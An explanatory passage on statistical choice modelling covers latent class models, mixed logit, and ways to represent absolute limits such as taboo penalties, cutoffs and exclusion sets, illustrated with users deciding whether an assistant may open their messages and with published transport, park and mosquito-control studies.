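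3. Set each class's share to the average of its membership probabilities over all the people in the sample.
4. Fit a separate logit for each class to everyone's choices, counting each person's choices in proportion to their probability of belonging to that class. Steps 3 and 4 together are the maximisation step.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new shares and weights, and continue until the results barely change.

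In step 4, a user in the messages example who has a 0.221 probability of belonging to group B would count as 0.221 of a person in group B's logit and 0.779 of a person in group A's. This replaces the difficult problem of fitting all the classes at once with a series of ordinary logits, which standard software can fit.

To illustrate with the shares alone, suppose the analyst already knows both groups' weights and starts by guessing that group B makes up 50% of users. With that guess, the probability of being in group B is 0.994 for users who refused twice, 0.398 for those who gave mixed answers and 0.003 for those who accepted twice. The average over all users is 33.5%, which becomes the new estimate of group B's share. The next three rounds give 30.6%, 30.1% and 30.0%, the last of which is the true value.

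No round can lower the likelihood, but the algorithm may stop at a local maximum, where every small change makes the fit worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) notes that the same starting values always lead to the same estimates, so analysts run the algorithm from many random starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. Train explains that if every class starts with identical weights, the algorithm does the same calculation for each class in every round, and the classes never separate.

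It can also be hard to tell when to stop running EM. Train ran 50 rounds on data from 508 car buyers in Southern California, who had compared their own car with hypothetical alternative-fuel vehicles. The log-likelihood rose by less than 0.05 per cent over the last ten rounds. Train still advises caution, because EM can become very slow before it reaches the maximum.

### Using age or attitudes to predict membership

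So far everyone has started with the same probability of belonging to each class. A membership function lets that probability depend on what the analyst knows about a person. It is usually another logit, with classes in place of options and personal characteristics in place of features:

s(n, c) = exp(θ(c) · z(n)) / Σ exp(θ(k) · z(n))

Here z(n) is a list of person n's characteristics, θ(c) is a list of weights for how each one affects membership of class c, and the sum runs over all the classes k. Only differences in weights between classes affect the membership probabilities, so the analyst sets the weights for one class to zero. s(n, c) replaces s(c) in the likelihood and in Bayes' rule.

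Suppose that group B includes 20% of users under 60 and 45% of older users. A membership function with a constant of −1.39 and a weight of 1.19 on being 60 or over gives these shares. Among users who gave mixed answers, the probability of belonging to group B is 14% for younger users and 35% for older ones. Among users who refused twice, it is 98% for younger users and 99% for older ones, so age hardly matters. A membership function therefore helps most with people who have made few choices or given ambiguous ones, and it is the analyst's only way to estimate group membership for someone who has made none.

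Age and gender are common choices for the membership function, as in *Evaluating Electric Micro-Mobility Related Mode Choice Stated Preferences* (2025). Boxall and Adamowicz instead used motives, asking respondents to rate 20 possible reasons for visiting the wilderness. They condensed the ratings into four scores, for challenge and freedom, appreciation of nature, social relationships, and escape from routine. Their membership function included these scores and whether a person's trips typically lasted three days or less. *Attitudes and Latent Class Choice Models using Machine learning* (2023) replaces the membership logit with a neural network. Training the network still amounts to maximising a likelihood, so researchers can calculate how uncertain its parameters are.

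Brown and colleagues advise against putting attitudes in the membership function, even though attitudes seem a natural choice when the aim is to recover norms. Attitudes and choices may share a cause, or choices may shape attitudes. For example, someone who has just refused nine offers to open their messages may say that privacy matters a great deal to them because they refused. The analyst would then be using an effect of the refusals to explain them. Brown and colleagues prefer characteristics such as how many mosquitoes live near a person's home, in a study of whether people would pay for mosquito control. They also mention the alternative of treating attitudes, like choices, as an outcome of class membership.

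### Choosing the number of classes

The analyst has to choose the number of classes before running EM. The likelihood alone can't determine this number, because a model with more classes can always fit at least as well as one with fewer. The analyst can't use the standard test for dropping parameters either. As Greene and Hensher point out, setting a class's weights to zero leaves the class in the model, with members who choose at random.

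The usual solution is to fit models with different numbers of classes and pick the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + K × ln(N)

K is the number of parameters and N is the sample size, usually the number of people. The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises complexity.

In Train's study of car buyers, each additional class added eight parameters (seven weights and a share). With 508 people, ln(N) is 6.23, so a new class lowered the BIC only if it raised the log-likelihood by more than 8 × 6.23 / 2 = 24.9. The eighth class raised it by 40.5 and the ninth by 23.5, so the BIC was lowest with eight classes. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) replaces ln(N) with 2, which reduces the required gain to 8. Among the models Train tried, the AIC was lowest with 25 classes. The two criteria also disagreed in *Mode Choice Heterogeneity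 Among Zero-Vehicle Households* (2025), which used latent classes to group travellers without cars. The AIC generally kept improving with more classes, while the BIC was lowest with three.

The number of classes that scores best is not a reliable count of the kinds of people in the population. In Train's study, the BIC was only 2.9 points higher for nine classes than for eight, on a total of about 12,900, and the spread of weights across the population looked fairly similar with eight classes and with 25. Boxall and Adamowicz, whose BIC was best with four classes, treat such criteria as a guide and also consider judgement and simplicity. The BIC can also select classes that correspond to no real group.

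### What comes out of the model

A fitted latent class model provides class shares, a set of utility weights for each class, and membership probabilities for each person. Greene and Hensher's study of drivers shows what these add to a pooled estimate. The pooled logit implied that drivers would pay 2.52 New Zealand dollars to save an hour on a two-lane road. The latent class model divided them into three classes:

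| Class share | Value of an hour saved (NZ$) | Weight on travel time (per minute) | Weight on cost (per dollar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 1.26 | −0.0051 | −0.245 |
| 32% | 3.39 | −0.0089 | −0.157 |
| 27% | 7.33 | −0.0090 | −0.074 |

The average over the three classes is about $3.58, well above the pooled figure. The drivers who would pay $7.33 put almost the same weight on time as those who would pay $3.39, and differ mainly in putting half as much weight on cost. The dollar values are safer than the weights for comparing classes, because differences in how consistently drivers choose affect the weights but not their ratios.

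The estimates for a single class can be very imprecise. In Train's eight-class model, the first class had a weight of −2.4 on purchase price with a standard error of 7.0, so the data hardly constrained it. The average weight over all the classes was −3.7, with a standard error of only 0.5. Some of the imprecision arises because Train calculated the standard errors by refitting the model to resampled data, and the numbering of classes is arbitrary, so the first class in one run may be the second in another. Analysts have to match up the classes before comparing their weights across runs.

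Researchers also have to name the classes themselves. Boxall and Adamowicz called theirs "escapists", "weekend challengers", "nature nuts" and "wilderness trippers", based mostly on the membership weights. They chose "escapists" because the score for escaping from routine had a negative weight for the other three classes. These labels are easy to remember, but they suggest more clear-cut types than the estimates support. Boxall and Adamowicz themselves note that many different influences affected membership.

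The model also doesn't identify people's reasons. Two of the four classes seemed to prefer parks where they had a lower chance of being allowed in. Boxall and Adamowicz suggest that these visitors valued the solitude that entry limits provide. That is plausible, but the weights would be the same if the visitors took a low chance of entry as a sign of a good park. In the messages example, a user might lose 6 units because they value privacy, distrust the company or have promised to keep a friend's secret. Users with any of these reasons would belong to group B, but only some of them would be following a norm.

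Some researchers try to get closer to people's reasons by letting classes differ in how they make decisions as well as in what they value. For example, one class might weigh every feature of an option while another ignores some of them. Hess (2024) reviews this work in *Latent class structures*. Such models often fit much better. In *What is really uncovered by mixing different model structures*, Hancock and Hess (2021) compared latent class models with model averaging, which combines the predictions of separately estimated models. They found some evidence of different decision rules, but concluded that much of the improvement in fit could instead come from people giving features different weights.

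### Classes that learn from experience

The standard model assumes that a person's weights stay the same across all their choices, which is a problem when people learn as they go. As the previous section described, pooling the data can also make differences between people look like learning. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (Sfeir, Hess and colleagues, 2025) allows for both learning and differences between people by giving each class its own way of learning from feedback.

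They reanalysed an experiment in which people chose repeatedly between two routes. One always took 5 minutes. The other took 2 minutes with a probability of 60% and 7 minutes otherwise, but participants knew only that it would take between 2 and 7. Each person made ten choices in a driving simulator, where they had to sit through the journey, and ten in an online questionnaire that just told them how long it had taken. After each trip, the model updates the expected time for the chosen route:

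new expectation = old expectation + α × (actual time − old expectation)

Each class has its own learning rate α (between 0 and 1), initial expectation, preference for either route and sensitivity to expected time. People in the first class initially expected the uncertain route to take 6.2 minutes and had a learning rate of 0.28, so a 2-minute trip would lower their expectation to about 5.0 minutes.

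Three classes gave the best BIC. The largest class, 49% of participants, mostly took the uncertain route in both settings. Another 22% took it in the simulator but strongly preferred the reliable route in the questionnaire. The remaining 29% switched back and forth more. Most people's membership probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

The classes seem to matter more than the learning. A three-class model without learning found similar groups of similar sizes, and its BIC was 1,775.6, compared with 1,739.6 for the model with learning. That gap depends on taking N to be the 83 people in the sample. If N were their 1,660 choices, both models would have a BIC of about 1,829.5. Over 15 random starts, the learning model's log-likelihood ranged from −818.4 to −802.7, equivalent to 31 BIC points, but the three classes kept the same interpretation each time.

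Class membership partly reflects what happened to people in the experiment, not just what type of people they are. The researchers chose at random who would start with the simulator, and those who did were more likely to belong to the largest class. The class shares also leave out the most consistent participants, because the researchers removed the 20 of the original 103 who had chosen the same route every time.

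## What does a random-parameter model recover instead?

A random-parameter model, or mixed logit, estimates how utility weights are spread across the population instead of sorting people into classes. In the messages example, the result would be a curve showing how many users lose 1 unit of utility when the assistant opens their messages, how many lose 6, and so on. The analyst has to choose the family of curves beforehand, and that choice can determine much of what the model seems to show about people.

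### Averaging over a curve

McFadden and Train define the mixed logit probability as an average of logit probabilities. In simpler notation, the probability of choosing option A is

P(A) = ∫ P(A | β) f(β | θ) dβ

P(A | β) is the logit probability for someone with utility weights β, and f(β | θ) is the density of people who have those weights. θ stands for the numbers that fix the curve, such as its mean and standard deviation, and these are what the analyst estimates. With repeated choices, the model multiplies before averaging, as a latent class model does, because the same β governs everything a person does:

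L(n) = ∫ P(n, 1 | β) × … × P(n, T | β) f(β | θ) dβ

A computer approximates the integral by simulation:

1. Pick trial values for θ and draw many sets of weights from the resulting distribution.
2. For each draw, multiply together the logit probabilities of the choices that person n made.
3. Average the products over the draws to get a simulated L(n).
4. Add up the logarithms of L(n) over all the people, and adjust θ until the total is as high as possible.

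Suppose w, the utility a user loses when the assistant opens their messages, is normally distributed with a mean of 2.15 and a standard deviation of 2.52. Suppose three draws from this distribution are −1, 2 and 5. Users with these values would refuse both offers, b = 2 and b = 4, with probabilities of 0.03%, 6.0% and 69.6%, which average 25.2%. With thousands of draws, the average converges to about 23.4%.

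Too few draws bias the estimates. McFadden and Train point out that the simulated probability is right on average but its logarithm isn't, so the number of draws has to grow faster than the square root of the sample size. The computer also has to reuse the same draws each time it adjusts θ, or the simulated likelihood will jump about for no reason. In their study of 4,654 people choosing between vehicles, going from 50 draws to 250 cut the standard error of the weight on luggage space from 0.90 to 0.59. (*MixDPO*, a 2026 paper, brings mixed logit to language-model training.)

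### One person's weights

The estimated curve describes the population. Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, showed how to work out where on the curve a particular person is likely to be. They used Bayes' rule, as for membership probabilities:

h(β | n's choices) = P(n's choices | β) × f(β | θ) / L(n)

The computer can reuse its draws to estimate one person's w, weighting each draw in proportion to how probable it makes that person's choices. For a user who refused both offers, the draws of −1, 2 and 5 get weights of 0.04%, 7.9% and 92.1%, so the estimate of w is 4.8. With many draws it is 5.0. Nearly everyone who refuses twice is in group B, where w is 6, so the estimate is too low. The method pulls it towards the population average, and this effect weakens only as the person makes more choices.

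Revelt and Train measured how quickly this happens with simulated customers whose true weights they knew. The weights had a standard deviation of 1. Before any choices, the estimate was off by 0.8 on average. The average error fell to about 0.72 after one choice, 0.45 after ten, 0.35 after twenty and 0.24 after fifty. Real data would give larger errors, because the simulation used the true population distribution instead of an estimated one.

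They then applied the method to 361 households that had answered 8 to 12 questions about which of four electricity suppliers they would choose. They held back each household's last answer and tried to predict it. Using only the population curve, the model assigned an average probability of 0.35 to the option the household chose. Adding the household's earlier answers raised this to 0.50. The prediction improved for 260 households and got worse for 101, perhaps because the last question sometimes involved trade-offs that the earlier ones hadn't covered.

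### What the approximation theorem promises

Researchers often cite McFadden and Train's theorem as the reason to trust mixed logit. It covers any population whose members choose the option with the highest utility, provided that utility varies continuously with the features of the options and the people, and that ties have zero probability. For any margin of error, some mixed logit matches the population's choice probabilities to within that margin for every kind of person and every set of options. The proof replaces the true utility with a polynomial with random coefficients, then adds Gumbel noise too small to change many choices.

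But the theorem shows only that some list of features and some distribution will work, so the ones the analyst chose may not. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* quotes Train's description of it as "an existence proof only".

Even an ideal distribution of weights can't make up for too few features. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) examines when models with varying weights can approximate every pattern of choice that a random utility model can produce over a fixed list of options. In all but special cases, the number of features must be at least the number of options minus one. Suppose an assistant can read a little, some or all of a user's data, and the amount is the only feature. A linear model can add a constant that makes the middle option more or less attractive to everyone, but apart from random error, it can't represent a population in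 which some people like that option best and others like it least. Adding the square of the amount as a second feature solves this. In the paper's application to DVD sales, with four products and two features, a linear mixed logit failed to closely approximate half of the 24 possible rankings.

### Choosing the distribution

The messages example shows what can go wrong with the distribution itself. The true values of w are 0.5 for 70% of users and 6 for 30%, which gives a mean of 2.15 and a standard deviation of 2.52. Here is what three common distributions with the same mean and standard deviation imply:

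| Distribution of w | Below 0 | Between 1 and 5 | Above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Normal | 20% | 55% | 0.1% |
| Lognormal | 0% | 55% | 1.7% |
| Uniform | 25% | 46% | 0% |

The normal distribution implies that a fifth of users like having their messages opened and more than half object moderately, but no user holds either view. These distributions match only the mean and standard deviation. Fitting a model to choices would give a different centre and spread, and so different percentages, but a normal distribution would still have only one peak.

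The same problem affects estimates for individuals. With the normal distribution above, a user who accepts one offer and refuses the other gets an estimated w of about 2.7. The latent class model gives that user a 78% chance of having a w of 0.5 and a 22% chance of having a w of 6. A developer who relied on the estimate of 2.7 would be designing for a value of w that no user has.

Analysts often choose a normal distribution when they don't know whether a weight should be positive or negative, as *logitr* (2022) notes. A lognormal allows only one sign, which suits something everyone dislikes, such as a higher price. Its long tail can imply that a few people have enormous weights, and Revelt and Train report that many researchers have found it hard to estimate. Uniform and triangular distributions rule out extreme values. This is risky when a few people may have a behavioural limit, which would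 matter when using mixed logit to estimate aversion to taboo trade-offs.

In the electricity study, Revelt and Train fitted four versions of the model to the same data, which gives a sense of how much the choice of distribution matters. Most households disliked long contracts. The share who preferred them, calculated from the published estimates, is between 29% and 32% in every version, so this finding hardly depends on the distribution. But the share who would pay at least half a cent more per kilowatt-hour for each extra year is about 5% with normal weights and zero with uniform ones, a difference that comes from the assumed shape of the tail.

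The version with only normal weights fitted worst, with a log-likelihood of −3,646.5. The best, at −3,618.9, used lognormals for two weights that should be negative, those on time-of-day and seasonal pricing. The normal version gave fewer than one household in a thousand the wrong sign on either weight, so correcting the sign can't explain much of the improvement. The lognormal's skewed shape probably suited the data better. Some estimates were still implausible. The time-of-day plan cost 11 cents by day and 5 cents by night, yet both versions imply that about a third of households would rather have paid a flat rate above 11 cents than take the plan. Some may have disliked the plan for reasons other than its price, but Revelt and Train consider the spread unreasonably large.

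Analysts also have to decide how weights vary together. Many assume they are independent, and *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) explains why this assumption is not neutral. The value of a person's time is their weight on time divided by their weight on cost. If the two weights are independent, people who care more about cost must on average put a lower value on their time. If the value of time and the weight on cost are independent instead, people who care more about cost must also care more about time. Analysts can estimate the correlations, but this takes more parameters. In a latent class model, each class has its own full set of weights, so the model needs no extra assumption to represent users who object to sharing both their messages and their location.

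More flexible distributions reduce the dependence on a single shape. One approach spreads a large grid of points over the possible weights and estimates the share of people at each point. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* describes one such model, by Train, which had 233,280 points and took 31 minutes to fit. Its results varied considerably with where Train placed the points, so the paper proposes estimating their positions too. Another approach, the logit-mixed logit, uses a formula to set the share at each point, which keeps the number of parameters manageable.

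Even detecting that weights vary can be difficult with only one choice per person. McFadden and Train applied their test to simulated samples of 1,000 choices in which half the people had a weight of −0.5 on a feature and the other half had a weight of 1.5. At the 5% significance level, the test detected the variation in just 8% of samples. It detected variation in 40% of samples when half the people cared only about one feature and the other half cared only about another.

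### Discrete groups or continuous variation

When researchers fit both kinds of model to the same data, neither wins consistently. Greene and Hensher compared them on their survey of New Zealand drivers. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, used two larger data sets, one of journeys that a smartphone app had tracked and one of hypothetical choices between COVID-19 vaccines. The table gives the log-likelihoods, where a number closer to zero means a better fit:

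| Data | Same weights for everyone | Three latent classes | Mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers (Greene and Hensher) | −4,095 | −3,533 | −3,595 |
| Journeys (Hess and van Cranenburgh) | −3,236 | −2,552 | −2,251 |
| Vaccines (Hess and van Cranenburgh) | −11,059 | −9,780 | −9,584 |

The latent class model's win over the mixed logit on the drivers' data is not clear-cut. The latent class model had 23 parameters and the mixed logit had 7. In the mixed logit, only the weights on travel time varied between drivers, each following a triangular distribution from zero to twice its mean. Everyone had the same weights on cost, being tailgated and the type of road, all of which differed between the latent classes. The BIC favours the latent class model by 34 points if the sample size is taken to be the 274 drivers, but it favours the mixed logit by 11 points if the sample size is taken to be their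 4,384 choices.

The two models' practical estimates also differed widely. The average value of an hour saved on a two-lane road was NZ$7.36 in the mixed logit and about NZ$3.58 in the latent class model. The mixed logit predicted that two-lane roads' share of journeys would fall by 9.3 percentage points if journeys on them took 50% longer, while the latent class model predicted a fall of 3.0 points. Greene and Hensher concluded that they could not call either model better overall.

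On the journey and vaccine data, the mixed logit fitted better than the three-class model with far fewer parameters. A logit-mixed logit fitted better still, by 71 and 165 points, but it had so many extra parameters that its BIC was worse than the ordinary mixed logit's. People in these data seem to differ along several dimensions, which three sets of weights can't capture well.

On the journeys, the mixed logit fit better than a plain logit but predicted new people's choices less well. It gave the choices of people left out of the estimation an average probability of 0.739, compared with 0.778 for the plain logit. For every model with varying weights, Hess and van Cranenburgh traced more than 90% of the improvement in fit to explaining why one person's choices resemble each other, which doesn't help predict a single choice by a new person. When the forecasts could use some of a person's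 earlier choices, the models with varying weights did better, which agrees with Revelt and Train's results.

The estimated spread may not measure how much people's preferences differ. Like a latent class model, mixed logit treats all similarity between a person's choices as the result of stable weights, so habit increases the estimated spread. For example, someone who takes the bus to work will probably take it home, whatever their weights.

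Latent classes suit populations that form distinct groups, as in the messages example, where nobody falls between the two groups. They are also easier to use when a developer needs an answer such as "30% of users refuse this". Continuous distributions suit differences of degree, such as how much people will pay to save ten minutes, where a few classes would hide most of the variation. If an analyst doesn't know which applies, fitting both models and comparing their conclusions is safer than choosing the one with the better likelihood.

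Hybrid models let the weights vary both between classes and within them. *Revealing additional dimensions of preference heterogeneity* describes a latent class model of this kind. A related model, the mixture of normals, gives each class a normal distribution of weights. In *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior*, Keane and Wasi (2013) found that no model they tried was always best. But mixtures of normals, and a mixed logit that forced certain weights to have the expected sign, typically outperformed both the ordinary normal mixed logit and the latent class model.

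For the messages example, a hybrid could have one normal distribution centred on 0.5 and another centred on 6, leaving few users in between. But the shape within each class would still be an assumption. If the standard deviation in group A were 0.5, the model would imply that 16% of that group enjoy having their messages read.

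## How can a choice model represent a limit that some people will not cross?

A logit probability can come close to 0 or 1 but never reaches either. So neither latent classes nor continuous distributions of weights can fully represent someone who would never let the assistant open their messages, whatever it offered. The model can only give that person a very large weight on keeping their messages closed, and the data don't show how large it should be.

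### Why the weights grow without limit

Suppose 50 users would refuse any offer, and an analyst fits a separate logit to them. All 50 refuse both b = 2 and b = 4. The analyst assumes that they give the benefit a weight of 1, like everyone else, and looks for the value of w that makes these 100 refusals most probable:

| w | Probability of all 100 refusals |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.07% |
| 8 | 36% |
| 10 | 87% |
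| 15 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 99.999% |

The probability keeps rising towards 100%, so there is no best value of w. The software stops once the improvement falls below a set threshold, and the estimate is whatever value w had reached.

Pooled estimation usually hides the problem, because other people's acceptances keep the weight small. But when the EM algorithm puts the refusers in their own class, almost nobody in that class accepts anything, and the weight grows with every round. Brown and colleagues had this problem with a survey of 257 homeowners in Madison, Wisconsin, who chose nine times between two mosquito-control programmes and no programme. In a pooled logit, the constants measuring each programme's appeal relative to no programme were all between 0 and 1.6. In a model with three latent classes, one class had constants of 236 and 237 for the programmes when disease risk was low, with standard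 errors of about 1,780. Another class had some constants below −14.

Brown and colleagues treat any constant beyond 3 or 4 as a warning sign in a survey this short. Someone with a constant of 4 would choose "no programme" over a given programme only about once in 50 choices, and nobody in the survey made more than nine choices.

Constant refusal does provide a lower bound on w. If w were below about 6.9, the chance of all 50 users refusing both offers would be less than 5%. For a single user who refuses both, the same calculation rules out only values below 1.9. Both bounds depend on the assumed benefit weight, which can't be estimated from the refusers' answers because they refuse whatever the size of the benefit. Refusals of larger offers would raise the lower bound, but they could never prove that the limit is absolute.

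Choice modellers have three main ways of representing limits, which differ in whether a large enough gain can still change someone's mind.

### A penalty for taboo trade-offs

People object to some trades because of what is being exchanged, whatever the price. Many would gladly spend money to prevent deaths but would be appalled to accept more deaths in return for money. Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, add this reaction to a logit as a fixed charge:

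V(A) = β₁x₁(A) + β₂x₂(A) + … + τ × I(A)

Each x is now a change from the status quo. I(A) is 1 if option A makes something sacred worse and something ordinary better, and 0 otherwise. The taboo penalty, τ, is negative for someone who dislikes such trades. It applies in only one direction, so giving up money to save lives doesn't trigger it. Its size doesn't depend on the amounts, so accepting one extra death adds the same penalty as accepting a hundred, on top of the ordinary weight on deaths.

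Chorus and colleagues tested the model on 99 Dutch car commuters, who said whether they would support national transport schemes. Each scheme would change the yearly vehicle tax by €300, travel time by 20 minutes per working day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by 5 a year, each either up or down. Every participant judged all 16 combinations. Nine of the schemes involved a taboo trade-off, meaning that tax or travel time fell while injuries or deaths rose.

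The researchers had hoped to estimate a separate penalty for each of the four possible taboo trade-offs, but the data were not rich enough. They settled for one penalty that applied to any scheme with at least one such trade-off. In the pooled logit it was −0.44. With each feature coded as 1 if it rises and −1 if it falls, the utility of a scheme relative to the status quo was

V = −0.63 − 1.05 × tax − 0.57 × time − 1.01 × injuries − 0.69 × deaths − 0.44 × taboo

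For the scheme that lowered tax and travel time but raised injuries and deaths, this comes to −1.15, which predicts 24% support. Without the last term, predicted support would be 33%. Actual support was 29%, so for a sizeable minority these trade-offs were clearly not an absolute limit.

Refitting the model without the penalty made the weights on injuries and deaths about 10% larger and those on tax and time about 10% smaller. An analyst who ignored taboos would therefore overestimate how much people care about safety in general.

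The evidence for the pooled penalty is weak. With a standard error of 0.23, it just missed the usual 5% significance level on a two-tailed test. Chorus and colleagues had predicted its sign, so they argue for a one-tailed test, on which it is significant. Adding the penalty raised the log-likelihood by only 1.7 points, and the model would have a better BIC without it.

The case for including the penalty is stronger when it can vary between people. In a mixed logit with a normally distributed penalty, the mean was −0.65 and the standard deviation 1.53, and the log-likelihood was 22 points higher than in a mixed logit with no penalty. But these estimates imply that about a third of people have a positive penalty, meaning they like a scheme more because it trades safety for money. That share is hard to believe, and it more likely results from assuming a normal distribution, as with the users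 who supposedly liked having their messages opened.

The same mean of −0.65 and standard deviation of 1.53 could also come from a very different population, in which 15% of people had a penalty of −4.25 and everyone else had none. For the 15%, a taboo trade-off would divide the odds of support by 70, which comes close to a behavioural limit. Researchers could use a latent class model to look for such a group, and they have since estimated taboo penalties by class in health choices.

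Chorus and colleagues also fitted a version in which the penalty and the four weights all followed lognormal distributions, which rules out positive penalties. Adding the penalty then improved the log-likelihood by only 6.6 points. By the BIC, that is enough to justify the two extra parameters if the sample size is the 99 people, but not if it is their 1,584 choices. Some of what looked like varying aversion to taboo trade-offs may therefore have been variation in how much people care about tax, time and safety. The best-fitting version, however, kept a normal distribution for the penalty. Chorus and colleagues say that their results need replication.

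A fixed penalty also implies that a large enough gain will outweigh it, which may be realistic. Chorus and colleagues cite Howard's study of organ donation, in which offering a payment made people less willing to donate, but a much larger payment made them more willing.

To estimate a taboo penalty, the analyst needs options that cross the same line for different reasons. If the assistant only ever opens messages to save the user time, the penalty always appears together with w, and the data determine only their sum. The developers would also have to offer to open messages for a purpose that users don't consider ordinary, such as finding a missing relative. Even then, the estimate might depend on how they described the offer. In an experiment by Tetlock that Chorus and colleagues describe, a government spent less on a hazardous waste cleanup, which freed $100 million for other uses but saved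 200 lives instead of 400. Support for the decision ranged from 35% to 72%, depending on how the researchers framed it.

### Cutoffs on a single feature

Some limits concern the amount of one thing, not an exchange between two. For example, a user may accept the assistant opening up to 20 messages per task but object to any more. Swait proposed a model of such cutoffs in 2001, which Ding, Veeman and Adamowicz (2010), in *The Influence of Attribute Cutoffs on Consumers' Choices of a Functional Food*, set out and apply. For features with a maximum acceptable level, it amounts to

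V(A) = Σ βₖxₖ(A) − Σ κₖ × max(0, xₖ(A) − bₖ)

where bₖ is the most of feature k that the person considers acceptable and κₖ is the extra utility they lose for each unit beyond it. Minimum levels work the same way. If κₖ is zero, this is the ordinary logit. If it is infinite, the person never chooses an option beyond the cutoff. Anything in between is a soft constraint, as *A Multinomial Probit Model with Choquet Integral and Attribute Cut-offs* (2021) describes it, which people can violate at a cost.

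Suppose a task adds 4 units to a user's utility and each opened message subtracts 0.05. The user's cutoff is 20 messages, and each message beyond that subtracts another 0.5. The user accepts 95% of the time if the task requires opening 20 messages, 56% if it requires 25 and 8% if it requires 30. Without the cutoff, the user would still accept 92% of the time at 30 messages.

The analyst can ask people what their cutoffs are. Ding and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Canadians about canola oils that differed in price, country of origin, omega-3 content and whether they came from genetically modified crops. Before choosing, respondents stated their limits on each feature. Choosing an oil that violated their own cutoffs lowered their utility, and including the cutoffs significantly improved the model's fit.

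But people don't always keep to the limits they state. Ding and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Green and others in which respondents frequently violated their own cutoffs, though less often on features that mattered to them. This is another reason not to treat an answer of "never share" as an absolute limit.

Stated cutoffs can also bias the model's estimates. Someone who strongly dislikes genetically modified food will probably both state a strict cutoff and avoid such oils, so κₖ may partly reflect ordinary dislike. People also adjust their cutoffs as they learn what is available. Ding and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by replacing each person's stated cutoffs with ones predicted from their demographic characteristics. They found some evidence that stated cutoffs do cause a problem.

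Other researchers infer cutoffs from choices alone. In two-stage models, people first eliminate the options that violate a cutoff and then choose among the rest, but these models are very difficult to estimate. If nobody in the data violates a cutoff, κₖ grows without limit, as w did.

### Classes that exclude some options with certainty

Brown and colleagues avoid infinite weights by setting some probabilities to exactly zero. Each class c has an exclusion set E(c), which lists the options that its members never choose:

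P(A | c) = 0 if A is in E(c)

P(A | c) = exp(V(A | c)) / Σ exp(V(B | c)) otherwise

where the sum runs over the options B that are not in E(c). The set can change from one choice to the next. The rest is an ordinary latent class model, except that a single choice can now rule out membership. A user who lets the assistant open their messages even once can't belong to a class that excludes doing so, though constant refusal still can't prove that someone does belong.

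Suppose 70% of users are in group A, where w is 0.5, 20% are in group B, where w is 6, and the other 10% would never accept. Someone who refuses at b = 2 and b = 4 has only a 36% chance of being in the group that would never accept, because most group B users also refuse both offers. Refusing a third offer raises that probability to 83% if the offer is b = 8, or to 99.6% if it is b = 12. The 99.6% figure is so high only because the model contains no group with a w of 20, whose members would almost certainly refuse all three offers too.

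In the Madison survey, the programmes would have added between $10 and $200 a year to each household's property tax. Respondents made three choices at each of three levels of risk from West Nile virus: 1, 10 and 100 illnesses a year per 250,000 people. The model that Brown and colleagues preferred had three classes:

- The largest, with 46% of respondents, never chose "no programme".
- Another 39% followed an ordinary logit.
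- The remaining 15% refused every programme at low and medium risk but followed a logit at high risk.

This model fitted almost as well as the ordinary three-class model, with a log-likelihood of −1,851 compared with −1,847, and it had 23 parameters instead of 32. Its BIC was 42 points lower.

The smallest class shows how easily an analyst could mistake a high threshold for an absolute limit. In the six choices at low and medium risk, 15% of respondents refused every programme. If the survey had included only those choices, they would all have looked like people who would never accept one. But at high risk, 6% of all respondents, or about two-fifths of this group, chose a programme at least once. A version of the model in which the class refused at every level of risk fitted much worse, with a log-likelihood of −1,877.

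It isn't clear that the largest class is following a norm either. Its members may have valued mosquito control at well over $200 a year. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say that the data can show how these respondents value one programme relative to another, but not how much they would pay to have a programme rather than none.

The analyst has to specify the exclusion sets in advance. Brown and colleagues recommend first fitting an ordinary latent class model and looking for very large weights. This is practical, but the analyst then uses the same data to choose the exclusions and to test them, so the improvement in BIC probably overstates the evidence for them.

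### Rules that weights cannot imitate

If a class simply vetoes one feature, a very large weight on that feature predicts the class's choices about as well as an exclusion set does. Ordinary utility models are worse at handling rules that depend on how the options compare with each other.

Cazor, Watling and colleagues (2024), in *A novel choice model combining utility maximization and the disjunctive decision rules*, constructed an extreme example. They imagined 3,000 choices between a fast but expensive route, a cheap but slow one, and a compromise. The travellers chose only routes that were best on at least one feature, so nobody ever took the compromise. An ordinary logit fitted to these choices gave positive weights to both travel time and cost, as though people wanted slower and more expensive journeys. In two of the three situations the compromise had the lowest total of time and cost,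 so the model could explain its unpopularity only by getting the signs wrong. It gave the chosen routes a typical probability of 37%, barely better than the 33% from guessing. A model based on the travellers' actual rule reached 50%. (The published measure of fit, the adjusted rho-squared, was 0.087 for the logit and 0.376 for the rule.)

The example was designed to make the logit fail, and its rule is not a refusal. *Should Optimal Designers Worry About Consideration?* (2015) cites other simulations in which the ordinary logit and mixed logit performed poorly on rule-based choices, so letting the weights vary between people may not be enough.

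Cazor and colleagues also analysed 4,355 real bicycle trips around Copenhagen, each by a different cyclist. A model with one logit class and one rule-based class assigned 27% of choices to the rule and fitted better than a model with two logit classes. But as they added more logit classes, the rule's share fell to about 13%, so roughly half of the apparent rule-following could have been ordinary differences in taste. With only one trip per cyclist, we also can't tell whether some cyclists always follow the rule or many follow it occasionally.

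Exclusion sets can represent some of these rules, because the set can depend on which options are available. For example, a user who always picks the option that exposes the least data would refuse to share senders' names when they could share nothing, but would share the names if the only alternative were to share whole messages. An exclusion set that contains every available option except the least intrusive one describes this user, whereas a fixed veto on sharing names does not.

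### What a refusal can mean

All these models describe what people do. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that placing a taboo in the part of a model that generates responses assumes the taboo is only a matter of behaviour and not a fundamental commitment. The opposite mistake is to treat every constant refusal as a commitment. Someone who turns down every offer may hold a moral limit, but they may also be unable to accept, object to the survey, not be paying attention, or be waiting for a better offer.

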